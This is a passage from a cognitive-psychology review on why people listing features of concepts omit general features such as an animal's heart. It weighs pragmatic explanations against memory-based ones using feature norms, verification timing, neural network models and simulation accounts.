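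Rosch and colleagues assumed that people retrieve features from memory both when they list them and when they judge them, but people may infer some features when judging. Someone who has never thought about a robin's heart can work out that it has one, because a robin is a bird, birds are animals, and animals have hearts. The answer is yes either way, so judges' answers don't show whether they remembered the fact or worked it out on the spot. Tversky and Hemenway describe this kind of inference, from larger classes to the smaller ones within them, as one of the main uses of a taxonomy.

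The "can fly" figures fit this account, but they fit another equally well. If people store flying with birds in general and not separately with swallows, robins and sparrows, they should list it for "birds" and often forget it for the others. But people may instead store the fact for every bird and not bother to write it down.

How much this inference matters depends on what the table is for. If we want to know what people can tell us about robins, it makes no difference, because people still know the two or three facts from which the answer follows, and their lists still leave the answer out. But it makes a large difference to theories that explain the similarity of two concepts by the features stored in both. A verified table lists a heart for both the robin and the cow, which counts as a shared feature even if neither concept contains a heart and people add it only when asked.

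Exceptions offer one way to tell whether people store a fact with a concept or infer it from the category. If people decided whether a bird flies only from knowing that it is a bird, they would say that ostriches fly. They don't, so they must store at least some facts about flying with particular birds. For hearts, the test would be an animal without one, such as a jellyfish. People who say that a jellyfish has a heart are probably inferring it from what they know about animals, and they may well be doing the same when they say that a robin has one.

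Researchers can also test what people know without asking them to list features. In a 2014 experiment, people named pictures while seeing a distracting word. Words for shared features of the pictured thing, such as "bone" and "skin", interfered with naming. Critics replied that many of these features were missing from the McRae norms for those things, so they couldn't be salient enough to have this effect. *Let's Not Miss the Forest for the Trees* defends the experiment by arguing that time limits and cut-offs keep norms from being exhaustive, so a missing feature may still be part of the concept.

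Participants in that experiment didn't have to decide whether the animal had bones, so deliberate reasoning is a less likely explanation for the interference than for the answers of a panel of judges. This is some evidence that unlisted features are connected to concepts in memory, but it isn't strong, because the norms did list some of the distracting words, and those may have caused part of the interference.

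Verification also misses how a feature differs from one concept to another, a limit that has nothing to do with memory. Judges will agree that cats and robins both have legs, and the table will then record legs as a shared feature. Murphy asks us to imagine a bird with a cat's legs. It would look very wrong, so people must know a good deal about how the two kinds of legs differ.

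## Do people leave out shared features because of how they understand the task?

McRae and colleagues offered two explanations for why participants in their 2005 norms preferred features that set a concept apart, and Kremer and Baroni summarise both. Participants may believe that the experimenter wants them to distinguish the concept from others, or these features may be the ones that stand out to them. If the first explanation is right, people could easily mention that a cow has a heart but leave it out because it seems irrelevant, whereas if the second is right, the heart doesn't come to mind.

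The first explanation is easier to test because an experimenter can change what people think the task is. The usual instructions don't tell people to distinguish one thing from another. The 2005 text, which *Salient semantics* prints in full, asks for "features of the word that you can think of" and ends by telling people to work reasonably quickly but to list at least a few. For a cow, "has a heart" fits that request as well as "moos" does. If participants thought they had to say what makes a cow different from other things, they either already had that idea or got it from the model answer about the duck.

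### What goes without saying

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in the 1970s that speakers expect one another to cooperate, and he divided this expectation into maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. If a child asks what a walrus is, a good answer mentions its tusks and that it lives in the sea. Saying first that a walrus has a heart would be true, but the child would wonder why anyone brought it up.

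In 1978 the linguist Ellen Prince described "tacit assumptions", beliefs that speakers assume their listeners already hold and so leave unsaid. Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, illustrate the idea with a woman who says she has to walk her dog and doesn't need to add that people have dogs and that dogs need walking. They apply the same reasoning to feature listing, where people prefer "goes moo" to "has a heart" and would hardly ever write that a dog is larger than a pencil.

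Speakers do something similar with colour. In *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015) had people describe one object among several to a listener. Speakers mentioned the colour more often the less typical it was for the object, even though the listener did not need it to find the right one. They rarely said that a yellow banana was yellow. Likewise, people expect a cow to have a heart, so they would remark only on a cow without one. This habit also affects what people write in books and online, and so what language models learn from.

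The comparison is limited, because people who list features of a kind of thing often state the obvious. Weir and colleagues reproduce some counts from the Cambridge norms in which 27 of 30 people wrote that a bear has fur. They treat the features in such norms as examples of Prince's tacit assumptions, since nobody who mentions a bear in conversation has to explain that it has claws. So a feature's being obvious can't be the whole reason people leave it out, or the lists would be nearly empty.

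Participants must therefore be writing for someone who knows less than the psychologist who will read the form. The pragmatic explanation, which is based on how people use language with a listener in mind, depends heavily on who this imagined reader is and what they already know.

### A speaker who wants the listener to guess right

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned Grice's idea into a calculation in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). Their approach, now called the rational speech act model, starts with a listener who takes words literally. If this listener considers all concepts equally likely before hearing a feature, the probability of guessing the right concept from that feature is 1/C, where C is the number of concepts that have it. This is the feature's distinctiveness.

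The speaker knows this and prefers features that make a correct guess more likely. For a cow, the probability of choosing feature f is

P(f) = (1/C_f)^α ÷ [sum over all available features g of (1/C_g)^α].

Later versions of the model include a rationality parameter, α, which represents how strongly the speaker favours the more helpful feature. At α = 0 the speaker chooses at random. At α = 1 the speaker is twice as likely to choose a feature that is twice as helpful, and at α = 2 four times as likely.

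In *When Redundancy Is Useful*, Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) used a model of this family to explain why speakers mention colour. They assumed that "banana" alone describes a blue banana poorly, so adding the colour helps the listener more than it would with a yellow one.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the speaker has 100 concepts in mind, of which only the cow moos and 50 have hearts, and can mention just one of these two features. A listener who hears "moos" guesses "cow" with probability 1, and one who hears "has a heart" does so with probability 1/50. At α = 1 the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of "moos", so the speaker mentions the heart about 2 percent of the time. At α = 2 the odds are 2,500 to 1, so the speaker mentions it about once in 2,500 times.

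The odds also depend on the contrast set, the other concepts the speaker wants to distinguish the cow from. The table shows the same calculation for three contrast sets.

| Concepts the speaker has in mind | How many have hearts | Odds of "moos" against "has a heart", α = 1 | Same odds, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 concepts, half of them animals | 50 | 50 to 1 | 2,500 to 1 |
| 20 words, as on a 1997 form | 4 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
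| a cow and 99 lifeless objects | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The middle row is a problem for the simplest version of the pragmatic explanation. Of the 20 words on a 1997 form, only the two birds and the two mammals have hearts. *Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities* also describes the concepts on each 2005 list as mostly dissimilar. If participants had wanted only to distinguish the cow from the other words on the form, "has a heart" would have been quite a good feature to list. At odds of 4 to 1, six people in 30 would mention it, which is enough to pass the McRae cut-off. But people rarely list hearts in the norms, so participants must have been thinking of animals that were not on the form, or they were not choosing features in this way.

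### After "moos"

The model above describes a speaker who says one thing, but the students in 1997 wrote more than nine features per word. Once someone has written "moos", the listener knows the animal is a cow, and more features can't improve the guess. A speaker who followed Grice strictly would stop there. One who had to fill ten lines would have no reason to prefer "gives milk" to "has a heart", because neither would help the listener any further.

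The pragmatic explanation works better if we suppose that people build up a description from several features, none of which is enough by itself. Suppose that 50 of the 100 concepts are animals with hearts, and 25 of those have fur. "Has fur" narrows the 100 concepts to 25. Adding "has a heart" rules out nothing more, since every furry animal has one, so the speaker can leave it out. A speaker who starts with "has a heart" narrows the concepts only to 50, and still needs "has fur" to get to 25.

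Unlike distinctiveness alone, this explains why people list many shared features, such as fur and wings, but not the ones that hold for all animals. The general features are true of so many things that almost any other feature implies them.

The counts for the bear fit this account only in part. Fur was mentioned by 27 people, claws by 15, teeth by 11, and cubs and paws by seven each. Nearly every animal with fur also has teeth, so once a listener has heard about the fur, "has teeth" helps scarcely more than "has a heart" would. Yet more than a third of participants wrote it. "Has cubs" would help much more, because it rules out furry animals such as rabbits, cows and horses, but fewer people wrote it. People presumably mention a bear's teeth because they picture the bear, and perhaps because they think of bears as dangerous, and much less because teeth would help a listener.

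Similarly, twenty-five people in the same norms wrote that a ladder is made of metal, which is also true of hundreds of other household objects. The "made of" option in the Cambridge menu may have prompted some people to mention a material whether or not it was informative.

According to *Salient semantics*, the main predictors of how often people list a feature are how many members of the category have it and how well it distinguishes the category from others. Sharks hardly ever attack people, but "attacks humans" separates them from other fish, whose attacks are rarer still. Every human has a kidney, but so do many other animals, and people are very unlikely to list it. We would expect people to favor distinguishing features if the pragmatic explanation were right, but also if those features simply come to mind more easily, so this pattern doesn't show which explanation is correct.

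### Changing the comparison

Experiments that change the purpose of the description are more useful here. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, argue that comparing two things helps determine which of their features count. If so, what people say about a dog should depend on what they are comparing it with.

Ruggeri and Feufel (2015), in *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task*, explicitly asked people to compare concepts. They gave 33 adults and 103 children in Italy the name of an animal and a list of 19 others, and asked for all the features that made the first animal different from the rest. They did the same with professions. Some participants described a dog and a doctor, and the others described a Dalmatian and a dentist. The names on each list were as specific as the one being described. Everyone had five minutes per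 item.

For "dog" and "doctor", 40 percent of the answers were features shared with at least some other items on the list, such as four legs or a university degree. For "Dalmatian" and "dentist", the figure was 5 percent. People wrote instead that Dalmatians have black and white spots and that dentists fix teeth.

A shared feature can still distinguish some animals from others, which may explain why the figure was as high as 40 percent even though people had just heard that they should list differences. Four legs distinguish a dog from a fish or a bird, but not from a cat. A heart would distinguish a dog from almost nothing on a list of animals, so the pragmatic explanation gives no reason to expect people to list it here.

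The drop to 5 percent is more surprising because, as Ruggeri and Feufel point out, participants could have given the same features for a Dalmatian as others gave for a dog. A Dalmatian has four legs too. One possible reason is that the word "Dalmatian" makes people think of other dogs, whatever is on the list in front of them, and having four legs doesn't distinguish one dog from another. This would also explain why people write "can fly" more often for birds in general than for a particular bird. If the word itself brings the comparison to mind, that would explain the 1997 forms too, where people seem to have compared the cow with animals that weren't listed.

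Ruggeri and Feufel's study doesn't show how much asking for differences changed people's answers, because it had no group that simply described a dog. Its 40 percent also can't be compared directly with the Cambridge norms, in which about three-quarters of a typical concept's features are shared. Ruggeri and Feufel counted a feature as general if some of the other items on a list of 20 had it, while the Cambridge figure comes from 638 concepts. Most of the participants in their study were also children, and 45 percent of the seven-year-olds' answers were remarks such as "It is not a snake".

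In a second experiment in the same paper, people had the opposite purpose. Ninety-four adults and 114 children played a version of Twenty Questions, in which they had to find out which of 20 animals or professions the experimenter had in mind. Asking about a rare feature is a bad choice in this game. If one of 100 candidates moos and 50 have hearts, "Does it moo?" will almost always get a no and leaves about 98 candidates on average, while "Does it have a heart?" always leaves 50.

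Seventy-two percent of adults' questions were about features that could rule out several candidates at once. When adults in the other experiment listed what makes an animal or profession different, only 24 percent of their answers were general in this sense, and the rest were specific to the item. The participants were different people and the tasks differed in several ways, but the materials came from the same lists and both groups of adults came from the University of Pisa. Adults clearly have no difficulty thinking of shared features when these are useful. Seven-year-olds found it much harder, and only 22 percent of their questions were general.

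This supports the pragmatic explanation, at least for features like flying and having four legs. Ruggeri and Feufel don't report whether anyone asked about internal organs, but that question wouldn't have helped because the list contained only animals.

### Living things and cells

People should be more likely to mention hearts when they contrast living things with lifeless ones. Beisbart and Reuter came close to testing this in a study that *Salient semantics* describes. They asked 102 people to list up to three features. Some were asked which features are characteristic of species of living beings, and the others were asked which features distinguish those species from non-living entities.

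Forty-seven percent of participants mentioned growth, 46 percent breathing, 35 percent reproduction and 31 percent nutrition. People almost never mention these features when they describe a particular animal, such as the turtle. So people do list very general features if the question is general enough, even when they can list only three.

We can't tell whether the comparison with lifeless things made the difference, because the published percentages combine the two wordings. The word "living" alone may have made people think of growth and breathing. A clean test would have kept the turtle and changed only what people compared it with.

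Another result from the same study is hard to explain pragmatically. About 10 percent of participants mentioned cells or organic material. But when Beisbart and Reuter asked people in a follow-up what percentage of species have various features, 64 percent said that all species consist of cells, and 68 percent said that all consist of organic material. The percentages for growth and nutrition were much lower.

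A speaker who wants to help a listener tell living things from lifeless ones should mention cells, because rocks don't have them and most people believe that every living thing does. Growth distinguishes them less well, since crystals and cities also grow, yet people wrote about growth nearly five times as often as they wrote about cells. Beisbart and Reuter suggest that people recognise living things by features they can see, such as growing and feeding, but believe that something hidden, such as cells, makes them alive. If that is right, hearts may be missing from the lists for the same reason, since they are inside the animal and people don't use them to recognise one.

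### Writing for aliens

Kremer and Baroni changed the audience when they collected their norms from 73 German-speaking and 69 Italian-speaking high school students in Bolzano, in northern Italy. They asked the students to imagine describing each word to an alien visitor who knew every other word of the language. The students had a minute per word and wrote about five phrases for each.

In this version of the story, the aliens know the words "animal", "milk" and "heart", and presumably what they mean. They are missing only one word, so the student has to describe the concept well enough for them to identify it. By Grice's reasoning, "an animal that gives milk and moos" is a perfect answer, and adding "has a heart" would waste some of the minute. The story probably encourages people to give distinguishing features, and Kremer and Baroni say they chose it partly to obtain the kinds of description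 they wanted.

It is hard to say what difference the alien story made, because every student heard it. Kremer and Baroni compare their lists with the McRae norms for the same concepts, but their students were younger than the McRae participants, spoke other languages and had a time limit, any of which could also have affected the lists. The German and Italian lists are fairly similar. Of the statements that at least ten German speakers made about a concept, 63 percent were also made by at least ten Italian speakers. We can learn something about the two languages from this comparison, but not about the effect of the story.

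A more useful test would have people write for an alien that has never come across an animal and doesn't know that animals breathe, eat or have anything inside them. If people leave out hearts only because they think the reader can take them for granted, they should start to mention them for this alien. If they still leave hearts out, the way they understand the task cannot be the main reason.

None of the norms or experiments described so far gave two groups the same words with instructions that differed only in what the reader knows or what the concept is to be compared with. Tanguay and colleagues varied the question, but asking about people's own families made the answers more specific. Evidence for the pragmatic explanation would have to come from a change that makes answers more general.

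Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because an instruction to include obvious things, such as what is inside the animal, almost names the heart. People might list it because the instruction reminded them of it, which is closer to verifying a feature than listing one. It would be better to ask how a cow differs from a chair, a rock and a bicycle, without mentioning organs. Based on the figures above, people should then be equally likely to list "has a heart" and "moos". If they still listed "has a heart" less often, the difference would have to come from which features come to mind.

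Testing people under time pressure is another way to separate the two explanations. McRae and colleagues pointed out in 1997 that tasks for studying concepts range from untimed ones that require a lot of reasoning to speeded ones that rely mostly on automatic processes. Someone who has to respond within a second has much less time to wonder what the psychologist wants to know than a student who spends two minutes on a word. If distinctive features still have an advantage at that speed, a misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to be the cause.

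## Do distinctive features come to mind more easily?

If the memory explanation is right, people don't list a heart as a feature of cows because it doesn't occur to them, and distinctive features should have an advantage even when people don't have to decide what is worth saying.

Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, offered an account of why some features stand out, although his subject was why people find some things more alike than others. He assumed that we know a great deal about any object, including whatever we can deduce from our general knowledge of the world. For each task, we draw up "a limited list of relevant features" from this store. Each feature has a degree of salience, which he wrote as f. The similarity of a cow to a horse is then

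θ f(features both have) − α f(features only the cow has) − β f(features only the horse has),

where θ, α and β are weights that vary with the task. A feature with a salience near zero hardly changes the result, whoever has it.

### Intensity and diagnosticity

Tversky traced a feature's salience to its intensity and its diagnosticity. Intense features are large, bright, loud or clear, and diagnostic features help to sort the objects at hand into groups. His example of diagnosticity was the feature "real", which is useless for sorting actual animals, since all of them are real, but very useful once the set includes a centaur and a mermaid.

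A cow's moo is both loud and diagnostic. A bear's fur is not very diagnostic, but it covers most of a bear's visible surface, which helps explain why 27 of 30 people in the Cambridge norms mentioned it. A heart is out of sight and barely helps tell one animal from another.

Intensity doesn't depend on a listener, so it clearly belongs to the memory explanation. Diagnosticity is harder to place, because a feature that helps a person sort animals will usually also help a listener pick one out. The two uses differ only in whether the person has a listener in mind.

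In his best-known test of diagnosticity, Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent chose Hungary. When another group had Norway in place of Poland, 14 percent chose Sweden and 60 percent chose Hungary. Tversky proposed that Poland led people to group the countries by politics, which in 1977 put Austria with Sweden, while Norway led them to group the countries by geography, which put Austria with Hungary.

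Much of the change occurs because Norway resembles Sweden and takes votes from it. The two Scandinavian countries together got 40 percent, compared with 49 percent for Sweden alone, a shift of nine points rather than 35. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Evers and Lakens repeated the studies in 2014 and found an average diagnosticity effect of 4.75 percent. The effect shrank to 0.41 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, once they removed this kind of vote-splitting.

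So changing the objects on the page may have little effect on a feature's salience. Distinctive features could still come to mind more easily, because people may have learned what sets cows apart over years of telling them from horses and sheep. But testing this would take a different kind of experiment.

### Checking features against the clock

Cree, McNorgan and McRae (2006), in *Distinctive Features Hold a Privileged Status in the Computation of Word Meaning*, used timed feature verification to test whether distinctive features come to mind more easily. Participants answered as fast as they could, and they did not have to judge whether a feature was worth mentioning because the experimenter supplied it.

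The researchers ran the task in two experiments, one with a noun before a feature ("cow", then "moos") and one with the feature first. People confirmed distinctive features faster than shared ones in both, according to the summary in *Feature Statistics Modulate the Activation of Meaning During Spoken Word Processing* (Devereux, Taylor and colleagues, 2015). The advantage held for both living and nonliving things.

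The experiment that presented the noun first is more relevant to how people list features. When "moos" comes first, a participant can guess "cow" before it appears and then only has to check the guess, whereas "has four legs" leaves dozens of candidates. This difference in cue validity would speed up the answer even if distinctive features were no easier to reach from the noun. When "cow" comes first, the participant goes from concept to feature, as in feature listing, and participants still responded faster to distinctive features.

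Timed verification has its own weakness, because people can sometimes answer without thinking about the thing itself. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, a study of people who cannot form mental images, describes an experiment by Solomon and Barsalou in which participants judged whether one thing is a physical part of another, such as a nose and a face. Participants confirmed true pairs faster when the false pairs were unrelated words, like "apple" and "cloud", than when they were related, like "apple" and "pear". When the false pairs are unrelated, judging whether the words go together is enough. "Moos" goes with "cow" and practically nothing else, so some of the advantage for distinctive features could come from links between words.

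This would still be a fact about memory rather than about how participants understood their instructions, but it would concern their memory for language more than their knowledge of cows.

### How a network learns to favour "moos"

Cree and colleagues had predicted the result with a neural network trained on feature norms. Mirman and Magnuson later rebuilt the network and described its parts. It has forty input units, and each written word switches on four of them in an arbitrary pattern. The input units connect to feature units, one for each feature in the McRae norms, and the feature units all connect to one another. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until each of the 541 words turns on the right features.

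When the network receives a word, activation passes to the feature units, which then raise or lower one another's activation until the pattern settles. Cree and colleagues found that, after training, distinctive features had stronger connections than shared features did, both from the word and to other features. The network therefore activates distinctive features quickly, and they help activate the rest.

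A simple case shows why training would produce this. Whenever "moos" is on, "gives milk" should be on too, so a strong connection from "moos" to "gives milk" never causes an error. A strong connection from "has four legs" to "gives milk" would cause errors for dogs, tigers and chairs, so training weakens it. The connection from the word "cow" to "moos" has to be strong because hardly any other feature points to mooing, so the word must supply most of its activation. "Has four legs" also gets activation from "has fur", "has a tail" and other features that tend to come with it.

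This is an attractive model of how people understand words, but using it to explain what feature norms leave out is close to circular, because the network learned from the norms. If "has a heart" is missing from the list for cows, the network learns that the feature should be off for cows. If the feature passed the cut-off for only two animals, the network would treat it as distinctive of those two and learn to switch it on strongly. The model can show how a mind might come to favour rare features over common ones that people do list, such as fur and legs, but it cannot explain why people list so few of the features that all animals have.

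### The stripes of a tiger

Lorraine Tyler's group at Cambridge had made a different prediction, that the distinctive features of living things should be weak. Their conceptual structure account is based on which features occur together. Animals with eyes usually have ears, a mouth and legs, and these features support one another, so activating one helps to activate the rest. A tiger's stripes get no such support, since nothing else about an animal makes stripes likely.

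The distinctive features of tools and other artifacts, by contrast, tend to go with what people do with them. For example, a saw's teeth and its use for cutting wood support each other. The account therefore predicts that distinctive features are at a disadvantage for living things in particular. The group developed the account partly to explain why some patients with brain damage know that a tiger is an animal with legs and eyes but can no longer say which animal it is.

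Randall, Moss and colleagues had tested the prediction on healthy adults in 2004, also with timed verification, and found the disadvantage they expected for the distinctive features of living things. Their neural network was also slow and inaccurate at producing distinctive features. Cree and colleagues, who found an advantage for both living and nonliving things in 2006, criticised those experiments. The Cambridge group replied in *Clarifying the Nature of the Distinctiveness by Domain Interaction in Conceptual Structure* (Taylor, Salamoura and colleagues, 2008) with new analyses of norms and response times, which again showed the 2004 pattern.

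Mirman and Magnuson attribute the disagreement between the two networks to their design. In the 2004 network, activation ran only from word to features, and feature units had no connections to each other. A distinctive feature could not help activate the others, so learning depended mostly on how many concepts had a feature, and the network learned common features best. This explains why the networks differ, but not why the results from two groups of human participants also differed.

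The Cambridge researchers have since argued that shared features are active first and distinctive ones later. Devereux, Taylor and colleagues had 34 people listen to 447 real words and 447 invented ones and decide which were real. They responded faster to words for concepts with many shared features. General information is enough for this task, which doesn't require anyone to tell a tiger from a lion.

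Devereux and colleagues then trained the type of network that Cree and colleagues had used, but with speech as the input. Shared features led from the 2nd to the 21st processing step, and distinctive ones led from the 22nd to the 50th. This is probably because a spoken word unfolds over time. Someone who has heard only the "bee" of "beetle" could be hearing "beaker" or "beach", so the first features to become active are those that many of the possible words share. Which kind of feature leads in this type of network can therefore depend on the input and the processing step.

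### Knowing early and writing down

Recordings of brain activity also suggest that people access general information about a thing very early. In a study that Devereux and colleagues describe, people identified pictures while researchers measured their brains' magnetic fields. Shared features had an effect within about 120 milliseconds, and distinctive features only after 200. *Integrated deep visual and semantic attractor neural networks predict fMRI pattern-information* reports the same order in a network that takes pictures as input. Amsel, Urbach and Kutas (2013) found that information about whether a thing is alive could influence a decision within 160 milliseconds, while information about whether someone could grasp it with one hand was not available before 300.

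These results don't fit well with a simple version of the memory explanation, in which people write down features in the order they become active. If they did, "is alive" should be near the top of every list for an animal, but people almost never write it. Either something stops them from writing what they already have in mind, as the pragmatic explanation says, or the early activation is too faint or too general for them to notice it as a feature. Amsel's participants also had a reason to attend to whether things were alive, because their task depended on it.

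Experiments on naming pictures don't favour distinctive features either. In *The roles of shared vs. distinctive conceptual features in lexical access* (Vieth, McMahon and de Zubicaray, 2014), people named pictures shown with distracting words. When the word was an animal's name, naming was about equally slow whether the animal had a striking feature of its own, like a zebra, or didn't, like a pony, although the researchers had expected distinctive features to matter. When the word named a part, shared features slowed people down more clearly than distinctive ones. With a picture of a camel, "knee" slowed people down if the knee was visible, but "hump" did not.

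In *Can the humped animal's knee conceal its name?*, a commentary on these experiments, Montefinese and Vinson (2015) point out that existing studies conflict about how much such properties of features matter. Distinctive features do well when the task is to connect a particular concept with a particular feature, and less well when a general understanding of the concept is enough. Listing the features of a cow is a task of the first kind, which is a reason to expect distinctive features on the lists. But it doesn't explain why people with eight lines still to fill don't go on to list general features.

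### Rare features and similarity

If rare features are more salient in Tversky's sense, two things that share a rare feature should seem more alike than two things that share a common one. Mirman and Magnuson tested this by asking 45 students to rate the similarity of word pairs from 0 (not at all similar) to 5. They paired each of 30 target words with two concepts. One shared a feature with the target that no other concept in the McRae norms had, and the other shared only common features with it. They matched the two kinds of pairs on how many features they shared and on how often people had listed those features. Pairs that shared a rare feature averaged 2.02, and the others averaged 1.62.

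More than half of these pairs shared only one feature, so students may have searched for it, and an unusual one would be easier to find. A second experiment, with 75 students and 36 targets, used pairs that overlapped about twice as much. The average was 3.30 for pairs whose shared features were relatively rare and 3.00 for the rest.

The ratings are good evidence that rare features weigh more when people compare things, and the students were not describing anything to anyone. But they had up to ten seconds for each pair, which is plenty of time to consider what is worth mentioning. The matching also relied on the norms, and two things that share a rare feature may share many others that nobody listed. If so, they are more alike than the norms suggest, and the rare feature is only a sign of that similarity.

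When Mirman and Magnuson ran the same pairs through the network, it reproduced the difference for the second experiment but not reliably for the first. They also report that the network made smaller errors on rare features, averaged over all 541 concepts. This measure favors rare features, because a unit for a feature that only two concepts have could stay off for every concept and be wrong in only two cases out of 541. Stronger evidence is that rare features came on more reliably in the concepts that have them.

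Brain damage reverses the advantage of distinctive features. Mirman and Magnuson cite findings that patients who are losing their knowledge of meanings mistake a fake for the real thing when the fake is more typical. For example, they might pick a camel without a hump over one with a hump. The researchers think rare features are strong in a healthy mind but fragile, because no other features support them. How easily a feature comes to mind therefore doesn't determine how long it lasts, and a feature that people hardly ever list may be among the last they forget.

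### Where a canary keeps its skin

The oldest version of the memory explanation dates from 1969, when Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people store facts about living things in a hierarchy and, to save space, keep each fact at the highest level where it applies. This principle is called cognitive economy. "Can sing" is stored with canary, "can fly" with bird, and "has skin" with animal. To check that a canary has skin, a person would have to go from canary to bird to animal.

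Collins and Quillian found that people took about 1.3 seconds to confirm that a canary can sing, 1.4 seconds that it can fly, and 1.5 seconds that it has skin. On their theory, people describing a cow list the features they have stored under "cow", so they leave out the heart, which is not stored there.

Carol Conrad objected in 1972 that the sentences also differed in how strongly people associate the feature with the concept. She asked people to describe canaries, birds, animals and other things, and counted how often they mentioned each feature. People seldom mentioned the features that Collins and Quillian had placed far up the hierarchy when describing the lower concept. When Conrad compared features that people mentioned about equally often, the number of levels made little difference to response time. "A canary has skin" may be slow to verify because the link between canaries and skin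 is weak, wherever people store the feature.

In 1978, Mark Ashcraft published feature lists he had collected for members of 17 categories. He found that the more people had listed a feature for a concept, the faster other people confirmed it. Later researchers trained networks with a single layer of features and no hierarchy, and these could also predict how quickly people verify features of categories such as "vegetable". So a hierarchy isn't necessary to explain the verification times, although people may still infer some facts from the category, as the ostrich and jellyfish examples suggest.

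Conrad and Ashcraft's results are among the best evidence for the memory explanation. If people left out a canary's skin only because it seemed pointless to mention, others would have no particular reason to respond slowly when asked about it. But they are slow, so whatever keeps features off the lists also makes them harder to reach or accept. A defender of the pragmatic explanation could reply that "a canary has skin" is an odd thing to be asked about, and people may hesitate because they suspect a trick. It is hard to say how much of a delay of a fifth of a second this could explain.

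A delay that small does not by itself explain why people omit a feature. The students in 1997 wrote only about one feature every 12 or 13 seconds, which gave them time to think from canary to animal and back many times. People list a fact only if something brings it to mind, and a few strong features can keep many weak ones from being recalled.

Suppose someone knows 700 features of a cow, of which 20 are strong and 680 are weak, and that at any moment each strong feature is 100 times as likely to come to mind as each weak one. They write down the first ten that come to mind, without repeats. About seven of the ten will be strong. Each strong feature will appear in about 35 percent of people's lists, and each weak feature, such as having a heart, in about 0.4 percent. The table applies these rates to 30 participants.

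| | One strong feature ("moos") | One weak feature ("has a heart") |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person lists it | 35% | 0.4% |
| Expected mentions among 30 people | 10.6 | 0.13 |

The heart would almost never reach a cut-off of five, even though nobody had judged it irrelevant. Each person would still write about three weak features, mostly different from everybody else's. The 1997 responses look rather like this, since seven out of eight features fell below the cut-off. But the calculation doesn't show what makes a feature strong. It could be how noticeable the feature is, how closely it is linked to the word, or how useful it would be to an imagined reader.

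### Reading features off an image

Lawrence Barsalou, a psychologist who has worked on feature listing since the 1980s, argues that someone who thinks about a cow re-creates part of the experience of seeing, hearing or handling one, usually in some setting such as a field. He calls this a simulation. He thinks the features people write down describe this temporary simulation, so a different simulation would give a different list, and he rejects the idea that people keep a list of features for each concept.

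On this view, people leave out the heart because they imagine a cow from the outside. Barsalou's laboratory tested this by asking about things whose insides are sometimes visible. People who described a rolled-up lawn were more likely to mention roots and soil than people who described a lawn, although every lawn has both. Likewise, people were more likely to mention seeds and red flesh for half a watermelon than for a watermelon. People told to form images gave much the same features as people given no such instruction, but people told to give word associations gave different ones.

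The lawn experiment fits the simulation account better than the pragmatic explanation. Roots don't distinguish a rolled-up lawn from a flat one, so mentioning them would not help a listener much. Defenders of the pragmatic explanation could still say that the phrase "rolled-up" makes the underside the topic. A cleaner test would compare people who know the insides of cows from experience with people who don't. If simulation explains the effect, vets and butchers should list hearts and livers more often than teachers do, even if everyone is writing for the same reader.

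Pattullo and colleagues describe how such a "read out" might go for a beaver. People would first report the flat tail, the big front teeth and the brown fur. Once they had nothing more to report from the image, they would turn to facts they know from language, such as that beavers build dams. The researchers predicted that people would list concrete features, ones we can see, hear or touch, even for abstract words. They checked this with concreteness ratings for the words and features in the Buchanan norms. The results were mixed. More concrete words got more concrete features, with a correlation of 0.83, whereas a strong bias would have produced concrete features for abstract words too.

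They still infer a bias from their regression's intercept of 2.78, which they read as the concreteness of features for the most abstract words. But they had centred the words' concreteness on its average, so the intercept applies to a word of average concreteness and is little evidence about abstract ones. Concreteness is also the wrong measure for the problem of the heart, because "heart" and "liver" are as concrete as "tail". The difference is that people can see a dog's tail but not its heart or liver.

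People probably don't rely on simulation alone. *What comes to mind first?* (2021) notes that few researchers have studied how people list features, and names Santos, Chaigneau and colleagues (2011) as the main exception. They found that the earliest answers tended to be words linguistically related to the cue, like "hive" after "bee", while later answers tended to describe the object and its surroundings. They interpreted this to mean that people start with word association and then turn to simulation. A brain-imaging experiment supported this interpretation, since early answers drew on language areas and later ones on areas involved in simulation.

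If so, list length matters, and norms that take only the first three words, as Antal and de Almeida's do, should contain more word association than the ten-line forms of 1997. Neither word association nor picturing a cow in a field is likely to lead people to list "heart", because the word seldom follows "cow" in ordinary speech and the heart isn't visible.

### What has no name

On either explanation, people leave out knowledge they struggle to put into a phrase, however vividly it comes to mind. English has separate verbs for the sounds of cows, sheep and ducks, so these sounds appear on lists. A camel's groan is just as distinctive, but most people have no word for it.

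Many of the unnamed features are distinctive, and leaving them out works against the usual bias toward distinctive features. The norms probably understate how much people know about what distinguishes each animal from the others. Asking people to draw the animal or imitate its sound would bring out some of this knowledge.

Hearts are not in this position, because everyone has the word.

### When conversation shapes memory

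A few findings bear on only one of the two explanations. Verification speed when the noun comes first supports the memory explanation, as does the link between a feature's production frequency and how quickly other people answer. Adults playing Twenty Questions had no trouble thinking of shared features once these were useful, which supports the pragmatic explanation. Early brain responses to general information also count against the idea that general features are slow to come to mind.

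The similarity ratings fit both explanations, because people had time to consider what was noteworthy.

The two explanations are hard to separate because one may produce the other. People rarely tell each other that cows have hearts, so a child hears "cow" alongside "moo" and "milk" thousands of times and alongside "heart" almost never. By adulthood, the word "cow" brings to mind mooing and not the heart, and an experimenter who times the answers will find a difference in memory. Grice's maxim would then cause the bias even if no participant thought about the reader, because other speakers had followed it for years.

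Researchers also disagree about whether a word always brings the same features to mind. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* discusses a review which concluded that it doesn't, because even features that seem central to a word's meaning vary with the task and the other words in the experiment. The paper objects that an automatic response can still depend on circumstances. A tap below the knee makes the leg kick without any decision, but the size of the kick varies. In the same way, "cow" might normally bring mooing to mind, but do so less when the task is about anatomy.

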